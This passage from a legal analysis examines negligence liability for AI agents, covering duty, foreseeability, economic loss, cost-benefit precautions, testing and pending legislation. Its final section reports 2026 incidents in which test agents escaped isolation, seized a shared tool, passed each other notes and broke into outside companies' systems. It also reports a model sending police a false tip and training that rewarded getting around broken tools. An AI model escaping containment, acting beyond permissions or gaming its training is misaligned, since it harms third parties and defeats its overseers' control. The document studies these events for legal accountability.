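Removing foreseeability from the duty analysis does not necessarily help claimants. Arizona has removed it, but does not presume a duty, so claimants must identify a special relationship or an established public policy that creates one. In *Quiroz v. Alcoa* (Gould, 2018), a family sued over the death of a man whose father had allegedly carried asbestos home on his work clothes. The majority held that the father's employer owed the son no duty because the family could not identify either basis for one. The kidney patient has no relationship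 with the model developer, so unless a statute protects people in the patient's position, the claim could fail in Arizona even if the developer had foreseen the exact injury.

A victim can also lose when a court assesses foreseeability in general terms. In a 2016 case where a customer shot other people in a bar, Indiana's Supreme Court considered only the broad type of claimant and harm, yet still held that bar owners do not routinely expect one customer to shoot another. The court could have described the harm more broadly, as violence among drinkers.

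Whether a judge or a jury decides foreseeability may matter more than whether the question falls under duty or proximate cause. *An Empirical Assessment of the Foreseeability Test* (Edwards, 2024) used differences between states' rules to test their effect on accidental deaths, infant mortality and the number of tort cases. Whether a state considered foreseeability under duty or proximate cause made little difference, but accidental deaths and infant mortality rose where judges decided the question. Comparisons between states can't easily isolate the effect of one legal rule, and any effect of foreseeability rules on infant mortality is likely to be indirect. Still, the finding suggests that Minnesota, which keeps foreseeability in duty and sends close cases to the jury, may be closer to New Mexico than the formal rules imply.

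Golanski (2012), an appellate lawyer in environmental and product cases, calls the Restatement's exclusion of foreseeability from duty incoherent. Cardozo's reasoning in *Palsgraf* gives some support to this view, because if people owe care only to those they might endanger, a judge must consider foreseeability to decide who those people are.

### Abungu's proposal

Abungu accepts that most states will keep foreseeability as part of the duty analysis, but wants their judges to apply it more generously when an autonomous agent injures someone. He argues that developers choose opacity and autonomy through abstraction, the engineer's practice of describing a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. In an example he borrows, the designers of a coffee machine think about water, beans and coffee, but not about where the beans come from. In his view, AI developers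 make a similar "abstraction choice" to leave interpretability aside when they adopt an enormous neural network and let it find whatever patterns make it accurate. They make another when they use reinforcement learning to reward a model for good results without specifying how to get them.

Abungu argues that a company that put accuracy and commercial success ahead of predictability has a weak case for escaping liability on the ground that its product was unpredictable. He limits the argument to personal injury, since tort law has long protected people's bodies more strongly than their finances.

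His proposed changes vary by state. He would leave Oregon alone, because judges there in effect presume foreseeability at the duty stage. Judges in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but may reject it for policy reasons, and he would let them do so only in extraordinary situations, such as a serious national security concern. His largest change is for states such as New York, where judges examine the particular facts. He would have them treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the defendant's agent.

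Abungu gives the example of a hospital whose agent schedules operations and wrongly moves a critical cardiac patient down the list, and the patient dies. Under a fact-specific test, the developer can argue that the mistake emerged from an interaction between its planning software and the hospital's data that no reasonable developer could have predicted, and may win before trial. Under Abungu's test, the family would establish foreseeability for the purpose of duty because a malfunction killed someone. The jury would still decide whether the developer had been careless and whether this kind of death was foreseeable. It could also consider whether someone else had fine-tuned the model so heavily that the developer should not be held liable.

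### Whether the premises hold

Developers choose opaque models, but often because nothing else would work. Abungu's more transparent alternatives include decision trees, rule-based systems and shallow neural networks. None of these could read a supplier's email, compare it with a contract and decide what to do. Without an opaque model, a developer usually could not realistically build a general-purpose agent at all. Abungu acknowledges that researchers who reverse-engineer neural networks have had most of their success with small networks and simple tasks. He answers that companies treat this research as secondary to performance. That may be true, but it does not show that more research would have produced an interpretable agent by now. He also writes that these design choices are "the reason the technology functions as it does," which comes close to conceding that a more transparent model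 would not work.

The premise is much stronger for some uses than for others. A hospital does not need a language model to rank heart patients by urgency, because conventional software can do that with rules a doctor can read. The premise is also stronger for autonomy than for opacity, because nobody has to understand a model's internal workings to make it wait for approval before it cancels an order.

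It is less clear that choosing an opaque model should make a developer liable. Abungu relies on American cases in which courts shifted the burden of proof to defendants whose conduct had left the claimant without evidence. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired towards a third, who could not prove whose pellet had hit his eye. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned unseen in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required when there was no lifeguard. But both hunters had been careless and the motel had broken the law, whereas a developer that uses an opaque model because nothing else can do the job has not necessarily done anything wrong.

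Abungu's proposal doesn't need this premise, because someone can owe a duty of care without having done anything wrong. Drivers owe one to other road users even though driving is reasonable. Under the Restatement (Third), an actor ordinarily owes a duty when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm, and a company creates such a risk when it releases an agent capable of rescheduling heart surgery. A judge can therefore find a duty without deciding whether the model had to be opaque. The jury can take up that question later, when it considers whether the developer should have built the agent differently.

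Abungu applies the argument only to developers, although half of it would also apply to deployers. A clinic has no say in a model's architecture, but it decides how much the agent may do without asking. Showing that a deployer owes a duty seldom requires a special theory, though, because deployers often have a relationship with the victim that already creates a duty, as a clinic has with its patients and an employer with its staff.

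### Objections to the proposal

Tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, whom Abungu discusses, argue that negligence liability for unforeseeable harm is unfair and unlikely to make people more careful, since nobody can guard against what they can't anticipate. Abungu replies that juries would still consider foreseeability when deciding breach and proximate cause. This answers the objection, because a developer would not have to pay for an injury that really was unforeseeable. Abungu adds that an easier duty test might encourage developers to use more transparent models, which is possible but speculative.

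Others may object that the change would unsettle negligence law or discourage innovation. Abungu responds that it covers only personal injury claims against the developers of autonomous agents, and that careful developers could still defend themselves at trial. He also notes that courts revised negligence law to deal with the new dangers of the industrial revolution. His claim that the category is narrow will be weaker if agents come to run much of what happens in hospitals and homes. Trials are expensive even for defendants who win, and some developers would settle weak claims to avoid opening their records. But victims now risk losing strong claims without seeing those records.

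A more awkward problem is that judges sometimes reject a duty for reasons unrelated to foreseeability. Cardi cites the litigation over a New York blackout that a power company caused through gross negligence. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a tenant fell on the dark stairs of his building. Although such falls were foreseeable, New York's highest court held that the company owed him no duty, because he was not its customer for the stairway lighting and liability to everyone in his position might have ruined the company. The developer of a model with hundreds of millions of users could make the same argument. Abungu's category of foreseeable injuries would not answer it, so he would also have to extend his strict limit on policy exceptions to New York.

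### Pure economic loss

Even if courts adopted Abungu's proposal in full, it would not help a business that lost money because of an agent's actions if no one was hurt. Such claims face a separate obstacle, the economic loss rule. American and English law generally impose no duty to take care to avoid causing others purely financial loss, even when the loss is easy to foresee.

In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors digging up a road severed a power cable and cut off a factory's electricity for more than fourteen hours. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory £368 for metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It refused a further £1,767 for the profit on four batches that the factory could not melt while the power was off. The contractors could have foreseen this loss as easily as the others, but it did not follow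 from damage to the factory's property.

In the leading American case, *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller. The Supreme Court held that the firm chartering the ship could not recover for the time it lost, because the ship belonged to someone else. A related rule covers products that damage only themselves. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court left the users of faulty ship turbines to their contractual remedies, and the House of Lords took a similar position on defective buildings in *Murphy v Brentwood* (1991).

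Courts are reluctant to impose a duty of care for purely financial losses, partly because such losses could spread without limit. In a 1931 case about accountants, Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." If an agent took down a payment network for an afternoon, shops that used it would lose sales, and so would their suppliers. Courts also hesitate because businesses can divide financial risks by contract or insure against them, and a negligence claim could upset the terms they had agreed.

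These reasons apply better to the payment network than to an agent that empties one identifiable person's account. The argument from contract is also weaker for people who had no chance to negotiate, or who had never heard of the company whose model caused the loss. Applying the rule strictly would give developers little reason under negligence law to prevent the financial harm that agents are especially capable of causing.

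Courts make exceptions, and the most useful one in cases involving AI agents covers people who take responsibility for information or services on which others rely. The House of Lords established it in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), a case about a bank's careless credit reference, although the bank escaped liability because it had disclaimed responsibility. American courts allow similar claims for negligent misrepresentation. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal applied the idea when it ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The exception suits claims against a deployer whose agent deals directly with the victim, but it seldom helps against a model developer that has never communicated with the victim.

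Some American states go further. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), a chemical leak at a railway yard forced an airline to evacuate its terminal. New Jersey's Supreme Court allowed the airline to claim for lost business because the airline belonged to a particularly foreseeable class of victims. California has allowed claims where the parties had a special relationship, as when a contractor's delays harmed a restaurant in the building it was renovating. But in 2019 its Supreme Court refused to extend this to businesses that lost customers after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2018 that a hospital group owed its employees a duty to protect their personal data from hackers, and that their claim could proceed even though their losses were financial.

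### Lost data

A court deciding whether the loss of a database is property damage or pure economic loss could compare the database to the spoiled metal in *Spartan Steel* or to the batches the factory never melted.

The claimant might argue that the deletion physically altered a disk. In 1991 the English Court of Appeal upheld a hacker's conviction for criminal damage on roughly this basis. But Parliament had already changed the criminal law so that altering data counts as damage only if it impairs the physical condition of the equipment. The argument also looks artificial when the disk still works and belongs to a cloud company.

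Treating the data itself as property is almost as hard. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that a database is not tangible property that a person can possess. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 allows English courts to recognise property rights in some digital things without specifying which. Ordinary files are weaker candidates for these rights than crypto-tokens because anybody can copy them.

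American courts have disagreed about whether harm to data and software counts as property damage, mostly in disputes over insurance policies. A federal court in Arizona held in 2000 that a company had suffered "physical damage" when a power cut wiped the programming from its computers' memory. In 2003, a federal appeals court held that customers' data and software were not tangible property, in a dispute over harm that AOL's software had allegedly done to customers' computers. Both courts were interpreting an insurance policy, so neither decision settles what a developer owes in negligence.

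The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers the destruction or corruption of data, unless the owner uses the data for professional purposes. A person can claim under it if a defective agent deletes their family photographs, but the car-rental firms in the PocketOS incident could not have done so. In England, those firms would also have had difficulty showing that the lost data was their property. A claimant there must normally have owned or possessed the property when the damage occurred, and their customers' bookings were stored in PocketOS's database on Railway's equipment.

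Whether data counts as property does not matter if its loss leads to an injury. Suppose an agent deletes a hospital's allergy records and a patient dies after receiving penicillin. The family's claim is for the death rather than for the loss of the records.

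## What reasonable care requires when behaviour cannot be fully predicted

A model developer that owes the kidney patient a duty of care is not liable if it took reasonable care. A company can often guard against a bad outcome without knowing how it would come about. This weakens the developer's likely argument that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do.

### The Carroll Towing test

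The formula B < P × L comes from a dispute over a sunken barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944 the *Anna C* lay in New York Harbor with a cargo of government flour. A tug's crew carelessly adjusted the ropes that held a row of barges, and the row drifted away. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its bottom, and it sank. The barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous evening and stayed away for about 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have noticed the leak and called nearby tugs, which had pumps.

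To decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of keeping someone aboard with the chance that the barge would break loose and the damage that would follow. Tugs were constantly moving barges around the crowded wartime harbour, so he held that the owner should have had somebody aboard during daylight working hours. The relevant probability was that the barge would break loose somehow, so the owner did not need to foresee the mishandled ropes or the tanker's propeller.

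The same reasoning applies to an agent that can fail in many ways. Suppose a hospital group uses an agent to maintain its patient records, and the agent could destroy them by 500 different paths, such as running a clean-up script on the wrong server. Each path has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a given year. If the paths are mutually exclusive, so that at most one can happen in a year, their chances add up:

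500 × 1/100,000 = 0.005, or 0.5%

Losing the records would do $10 million of harm to patients, so the expected harm is

0.005 × $10,000,000 = $50,000 a year

A permission limit that stops the agent from deleting or overwriting records costs $40,000 a year. The hospital group should have it, although no single path to that harm was likely, because the limit blocks every path at once. Its cost should therefore be compared with the combined risk of all the paths. If the group's lawyers compare it with the expected harm from each path separately, which is only $100 a year, the limit will wrongly seem far too expensive.

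Other precautions give different results. The table assumes in each row that the hospital group has taken none of the other precautions.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected harm prevented | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix one known path | $1,000 | $100 | No |
| Permission limit that blocks all 500 paths | $40,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Permission limit that blocks only 350 paths | $40,000 | $35,000 | No |
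| Separate backup that reduces the loss to $1 million | $15,000 | $45,000 | Yes |

The value of each precaution also depends on which others are in place. Once the hospital group has the backup, the remaining expected harm is only $5,000 a year, and the limit is no longer worth its $40,000 cost. A claimant who complains about the missing limit may therefore lose to a defendant with good backups. PocketOS could not have used this defence, because its backups were in the volume that the agent deleted.

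Counting outcomes is more realistic than listing 500 paths and giving each a probability, which nobody can do in practice. If 2,000 similar deployments have ten record losses a year in total, the yearly chance of a loss for each is about 0.5%, whatever paths led to the losses.

### What the calculation leaves out

For a new model, there may be no deployments to count. One expert might put the chance of losing the records at 0.5% and another at 0.05%. The lower estimate would reduce the expected harm to $5,000 and reverse the answer, and the formula offers no way to choose between the two. Hand gave no figures in *Carroll Towing*, and American judges rarely explain the formula to juries. They usually tell jurors only to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done.

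The calculation also does not account for who gains and who loses. The hospital group saves $40,000 by leaving out the limit, while the patients bear the risk and may get none of the savings. English judges have sometimes been uneasy about this. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing in the road outside the ground. Balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. But Lord Reid added that the difficulty of taking precautions should not count in the club's favour, and that if the club could not play there without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all.

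Courts also rarely consider how much of an activity a careful defendant should carry on. If the hospital group installs the same agent in ten more hospitals with the same precautions, the expected harm rises, but the group has not necessarily become careless.

The burden of a precaution includes any benefits people lose because of it. A permission limit might stop an agent from correcting a dangerous error in a patient's allergy record overnight. The $40,000 in the example should include that loss, which may be harder to estimate than the staff time.

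### Negligence and general-purpose models

Most legal scholars who write about AI liability have preferred other rules to negligence. But Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for developing and releasing foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most agents run. He argues that a flexible rule is better suited to a technology with uses as different as writing software and giving financial advice.

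Negligence also covers situations that product liability may not, including internal use and open-source releases. OpenAI had not sold the agents that hacked into Hugging Face during a test, but a claimant suing in negligence could still argue that OpenAI had run the test carelessly.

Ramakrishnan's other main argument is that negligence takes better account of benefits to people who never pay the developer. Suppose a developer would earn $20 million from a model that causes $30 million of harm and gives other people $100 million of benefits. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose money and might not release the model, although the release would do more good than harm. A jury deciding whether the release was careless can consider the $100 million.

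This argument could excuse too much if juries applied it loosely. A developer should not be able to justify leaving out a confirmation step by pointing to everything AI does for medicine. The only benefits that count against a precaution are the ones it would take away, and people would lose very little if an agent had to ask before deleting a database.

Ramakrishnan calls his defence of negligence qualified. Besides the malfunction doctrine, he wants courts to recognise a duty of care for financial or emotional harm when a model behaves very much like a person committing a serious wrong. This duty would help people whose bank accounts are emptied by an agent, who might otherwise lose their case under the economic loss rule. It would probably not help the car-rental firms in the PocketOS incident if a court saw the deletion as a mistake. He also accepts that the threat of liability may discourage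 developers from investigating risks.

Critics of negligence object that claimants cannot show what better testing would have found, because that testing never took place. The kidney patient would have to identify a test that a reasonable developer would have run, then persuade the jury that it would have revealed the agent's habit of acting on deadlines and that the developer would have corrected it. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, also questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to other people.

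The malfunction doctrine would help some claimants overcome the difficulty of proving breach. It resembles the rule from *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not show what had gone wrong inside, but the court allowed an inference of carelessness because barrels do not normally fall out of windows when people handle them carefully. The inference is less secure for agents, because even careful developers may sometimes produce agents that hack into other companies' systems. The claimant may still have to prove factual causation, which is difficult without knowing what the developer should have done differently.

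Claimants can often avoid the problem by arguing that the defendant should have contained the agent better, rather than tested it better. If a confirmation step would have blocked the cancellation of the tubing contract, the patient does not have to explain why the agent cancelled it or which test would have revealed that behaviour. This approach works best against the system builder or the clinic, because they usually decide what the agent may do without approval. It works less well against a developer that supplied only the model.

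### Testing before release in Delta v. CrowdStrike

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled roughly 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October.

The fault was obscure. The update made the software check a 21st input when the program supplied only 20, so it read memory it should not have accessed. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tried the update on a single computer before releasing it. Delta could therefore argue that a very cheap test would have caught the error even if no engineer could have predicted it.

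In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to proceed with its claims for gross negligence and computer trespass, and with part of its fraud claim. She decided only that Delta's allegations, if true, could support those claims, so the ruling does not establish that CrowdStrike was careless. CrowdStrike has blamed Delta for the airline's slow recovery, since other airlines were flying normally sooner.

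Delta alleged gross negligence partly because of its contract with CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike says the contract and Georgia law limit any damages to a few million dollars. But Georgia courts generally do not let a company use a contract term to escape liability for gross negligence, which in Georgia means failing to take even slight care. Whether Delta recovers most of its losses or a small fraction could therefore depend on how careless CrowdStrike was. A business that buys an AI agent under similar terms would face the same problem. An injured stranger, who has no contract with the developer, would need to prove only ordinary negligence.

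The update crashed computers almost as soon as they loaded it, which made the failure easy to detect. An agent may work properly thousands of times before it does something disastrous. If the hospital group's agent performs 1,000 tasks a year, a 0.5% yearly chance of losing the records is one disaster in 200,000 tasks. To be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher, a developer testing with ordinary tasks would need about 600,000 runs without a disaster.

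Testers are much more likely to find rare failures if they choose dangerous situations. They might give the agent a failed login, a nearby file containing a password that grants broad access, and a task it can finish only by deleting something. If the agent misbehaves in one out of fifty such situations, testers have about a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once in 150 runs. A developer that ran only ordinary tasks could not fairly claim that the failure was too rare to find.

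A gradual release is another inexpensive precaution. CrowdStrike sent the faulty update to its customers all at once, and after the outage it began releasing this kind of update in stages. A developer that first gives a new agent to 1% of its customers can discover failures that its tests missed while most customers are still using the old version. Those first customers still bear a risk, so a gradual release is useful in addition to testing but is a poor substitute for it.

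### Care by developers and deployers

A developer takes precautions mainly by evaluating the agent, limiting what it can do and monitoring it after release. It can justify spending far more on these than any one customer could because it can spread the cost. If 10,000 customers face the same risk as the hospital group, the total expected harm is $500 million a year. A $20 million change to the model that prevents a tenth of that harm is worth making, although no customer could sensibly pay for it alone.

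A deployer can take precautions mainly by limiting an agent's permissions, keeping backups and supervising the agent, and it can adapt these measures to its own work. The clinic could have let its agent cancel contracts for printer paper but not for dialysis tubing. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses a self-driving car with a hospital patient who does not know that staff are using AI. Such a patient can't take precautions, so the hospital must.

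Deployers may struggle to foresee an AI system's mistakes. The law professor Andrew Selbst argued in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that people often use AI because it finds patterns they cannot see. A doctor gains little from an AI system by following only the recommendations they already agree with, but may have no way of recognising errors in the others. Selbst also argued that people have limited ability to supervise machines, especially when they must suddenly take over, as in a partly automated car. He expected injured people to lose many negligence claims because users could not reasonably have foreseen the errors.

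His argument applies better to advice than to actions. A radiologist may be unable to tell that an AI system has misread a scan, but a hospital can deny an agent permission to delete patient records without understanding why it would delete them. Deployers can therefore limit the damage from errors they could not have predicted individually.

Selbst's point about the limits of human supervision is harder to answer. Suppose an agent asks an office manager to approve 400 actions a day. At thirty seconds each, the approvals take three hours and twenty minutes, and after a few weeks the manager will probably click "yes" without reading most of them. A deployer that relies on this supervision may be paying for an ineffective precaution. It would do better to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, which might leave the manager with three requests a day.

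### Industry custom and published standards

A defendant will often argue that it did what everyone else in the industry does. This is useful evidence because it suggests the missing precaution was expensive, unfamiliar or not very effective, but it does not prove that the defendant took reasonable care.

The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a storm sank one barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed weather forecasts that would have led them to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Hand held the owner liable anyway, because a receiver was cheap and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

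English courts give common practice somewhat more weight. For decades British shipyards did little about the noise that was deafening their workers. In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), the judge held that employers who had followed the rest of the industry were negligent only from about 1963, when the government published a pamphlet on noise and hearing. After that they had reliable advice, and suitable ear protection was available.

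Industry custom is weak evidence of reasonable care when the industry is new and a few companies can set the custom. If every major developer sold coding agents that could delete live data without approval, that would be little evidence that requiring approval was too expensive, because customers might simply have preferred faster agents. But if most developers required approval and one did not, a claimant could cite the majority's practice as strong evidence that the precaution was practical.

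Published standards can serve the same purpose. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed a White House commitment that, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), sets out layers of controls and audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", and LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* describes the testing under it as voluntary. A company that signed and then skipped the tests could not be sued merely for breaking a voluntary promise, but its signature would weaken any later argument to a jury that such testing was unreasonable.

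More detailed standards may follow. A House bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to write security standards for agents within a year of becoming law. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. Federal cybersecurity agencies have already issued guidance. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), it indicates that companies should expect to govern, monitor and explain what their agents do.

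Failing to follow a voluntary standard is evidence of carelessness, and following one is evidence of care, but the jury can reject either inference. Breaking a safety statute is more serious. In many American states, an unexcused violation counts as negligence in itself if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened. A vague standard such as "monitor agents appropriately" doesn't help either side much, because the jury must still decide what was appropriate. A rule that backups must be stored where the agent can't access them gives the jury something definite to apply.

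### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Congress could define by statute what reasonable care requires to address AI agents that hack into computers. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill about such agents, the AI Agent Accountability Act, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits these incidents badly. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the current statute for a charge. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that one provision of the Act already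 has a recklessness standard. But that standard applies to the damage, and the access itself must still be intentional.

According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the Hawley-Murphy bill would amend this law to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable. Developers would be liable if they knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against it. Operators, the people or businesses running the agent, would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases against both groups.

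The developer's standard is close to ordinary negligence, but it would settle much of the argument over foreseeability. A developer would meet the knowledge requirement if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, even if it did not foresee the target or the method. Leading developers routinely measure their models' hacking ability, so they could hardly deny knowing that. Most of the dispute would be about whether their safeguards were reasonable, which a court could approach much as Hand approached the unattended barge. Operators would be much less exposed to liability, because a hospital that had no idea its agent might hack anyone would not meet the knowledge requirement.

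Accounts of the bill differ. Roll Call reports that Hawley planned to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, whereas *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes liability for developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that carelessly failed to consider the risk might be negligent without being reckless. American law seldom imposes criminal penalties for ordinary carelessness, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, so defendants would have a strong reason to argue that the bill requires recklessness.

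Reports from early October also disagree about whether the senators had introduced the bill. Roll Call and LaCasse wrote that they planned to, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had. Representative Lori Trahan has released a competing draft that, as Stanciuc explains, would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

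Neither reading of the Hawley-Murphy bill would help the kidney patient, because the clinic's agent did not hack into anything and had permission to cancel the contract.

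## When earlier incidents and test results make a harm foreseeable

Suppose that three months before the clinic ran out of tubing, another copy of the same purchasing agent cancelled a restaurant's linen contract. The restaurant got by with borrowed tablecloths but complained to the system builder. The kidney patient could win the case against the builder because that complaint gave the builder notice, which is information that made a defendant aware of a risk, or should have. The complaint is not evidence against the clinic, which never heard about the linen.

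If the builder's staff read the complaint, the builder had actual notice. It had constructive notice of anything its staff would have learned by taking reasonable care. In *Ortega v. Kmart* (2001), a shopper slipped on a puddle of milk and could not prove how long it had been there. California's Supreme Court held that a jury could infer the milk had been there long enough for staff to find it, because the store could not show that anyone had inspected the aisle within a reasonable time. A builder that never looks at its agents' logs is in much the same position, because it cannot show that it checked for problems either.

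The outcome of a case can depend on when a danger became known. In 1947 a spinal anaesthetic paralysed two patients at an English hospital because disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through cracks too fine to see. A textbook first drew attention to this danger in 1951. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), Lord Justice Denning wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," and the Court of Appeal held that the hospital had not been negligent.

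A defendant with above-average knowledge of a danger may have to take above-average precautions. The judge said this about employers in *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), where a factory worker had died of a cancer caused by machine oil. The company's doctor had known about the risk and had not warned the workers, and the judge held the company liable.

### Other similar incidents

Claimants often prove that a defendant had notice of a danger with what American lawyers call "other similar incidents". A judge will normally admit evidence of an earlier accident only if the claimant shows that it was substantially similar to the one at issue. Without this rule, much of a trial could be spent on other people's accidents, and jurors might punish the defendant for those.

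How similar an earlier incident must be depends on what the claimant is trying to prove. If the patient offers the linen incident as evidence that the agent was defective, the judge will look for much the same cause and circumstances. Less similarity is needed to show that the defendant had notice of the danger. California's Supreme Court held in *Laird v. T.W. Mather* (1958) that the earlier accident then only has to be one that would have drawn the defendant's attention to the danger. English judges first ask whether the earlier incident is relevant. In *O'Brien v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2005), a man suing over his wrongful murder conviction wanted to show that the same officers had behaved similarly in other investigations. The House of Lords allowed this, but left judges free to exclude such evidence if it would make a trial unfair or unmanageable.

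The parties can therefore argue about how to describe the earlier incident as well as the harm. The builder will call it a mix-up over tablecloths, and the patient will say an agent cancelled a supply contract without asking. In *Jackson v. Firestone* (1986), a case about an exploding truck wheel, a federal appeals court held that the alleged defect determines which other accidents are similar. That is a fairly good way to choose between the descriptions. If the patient's complaint is that the product had no confirmation step, the earlier incident is similar, because a confirmation step would have prevented it too.

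The same approach helps when a developer objects, as developers often will, that the earlier incident involved an older version of the model. That objection is strong if the claimant blames the model's training, which may have changed since, but weak if the claimant blames a missing limit on what the agent could delete and the limit is still missing.

Courts have sometimes defined similarity very narrowly. In *Glanville v Sutton* (1928), a horse known to bite other horses bit a man, and the English court held that its owner had no notice that it would bite people. A company whose agent had only ever deleted test files might similarly argue that it had no notice the agent would delete other files. But the case concerned a special rule of strict liability for animals, and a modern negligence court would probably expect the company to foresee that risk.

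### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. The break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented, because OpenAI published a long account of it in August, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The table uses that account for the dates up to 21 July.

| Date | What had happened | Who knew | What a reasonable laboratory in their position should have foreseen |
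|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents had reached the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI | Agents may get out of an isolated test again |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents in a hacking test | OpenAI's on-call staff | The agents may attack the systems around them |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared software tool | OpenAI's incident responders | Fixing the known weaknesses may not be enough, and outsiders may get hurt |
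| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in | Everyone | Any laboratory's hacking test may reach a real company |
| 30 July to September | Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins | Everyone | An ordinary set-up mistake can have the same result |
| Later | Anthropic reported that a model had sent police a false tip | Everyone | An agent that can send messages may accuse an innocent person |

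The first sign of trouble at OpenAI came on 8 May, in a training run unrelated to any hacking test. An agent was filling in a spreadsheet that referred to files on the internet, which it could not reach. It tried to get to them by attacking the shared tool, and failed. Other agents later succeeded. They also began using the tool to leave each other notes, which grew into a kind of message board.

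When the alert came on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Eight days later, responders found that agents had taken over the tool. OpenAI took the tool offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for material to help them with the test.

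OpenAI's best argument, that the agents got out in July through a weakness nobody had known about, concerns the manner of the harm. By 7 July, OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet and take over an internal system, and a reasonable laboratory would have expected them to find another way out. OpenAI could have kept the tests offline until the agents had no possible route to the internet, or had somebody watch them closely enough to stop them within minutes. It could even have anticipated the victim, since its investigation found that agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI noticed this in May, so it may only amount to constructive notice.

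OpenAI also writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or did not see its significance. That is a poor defence to negligence. In *Stokes*, the company could be liable whether or not its doctor had told the directors about the oil. A laboratory needs a way for a team that sees an agent escape to tell the people who decide whether testing continues.

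There is less independent evidence about these early warnings than about the break-in itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Courts do not judge negligence with hindsight, as *Roe* shows, but OpenAI's staff saw the June alert that same month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI found cases where training had rewarded agents for getting around broken tools. A claimant could argue that a careful developer would have checked for this during training.

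Other laboratories knew none of this on 7 July, but from 21 July they had a specific example, and more followed. Axios reported in August that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

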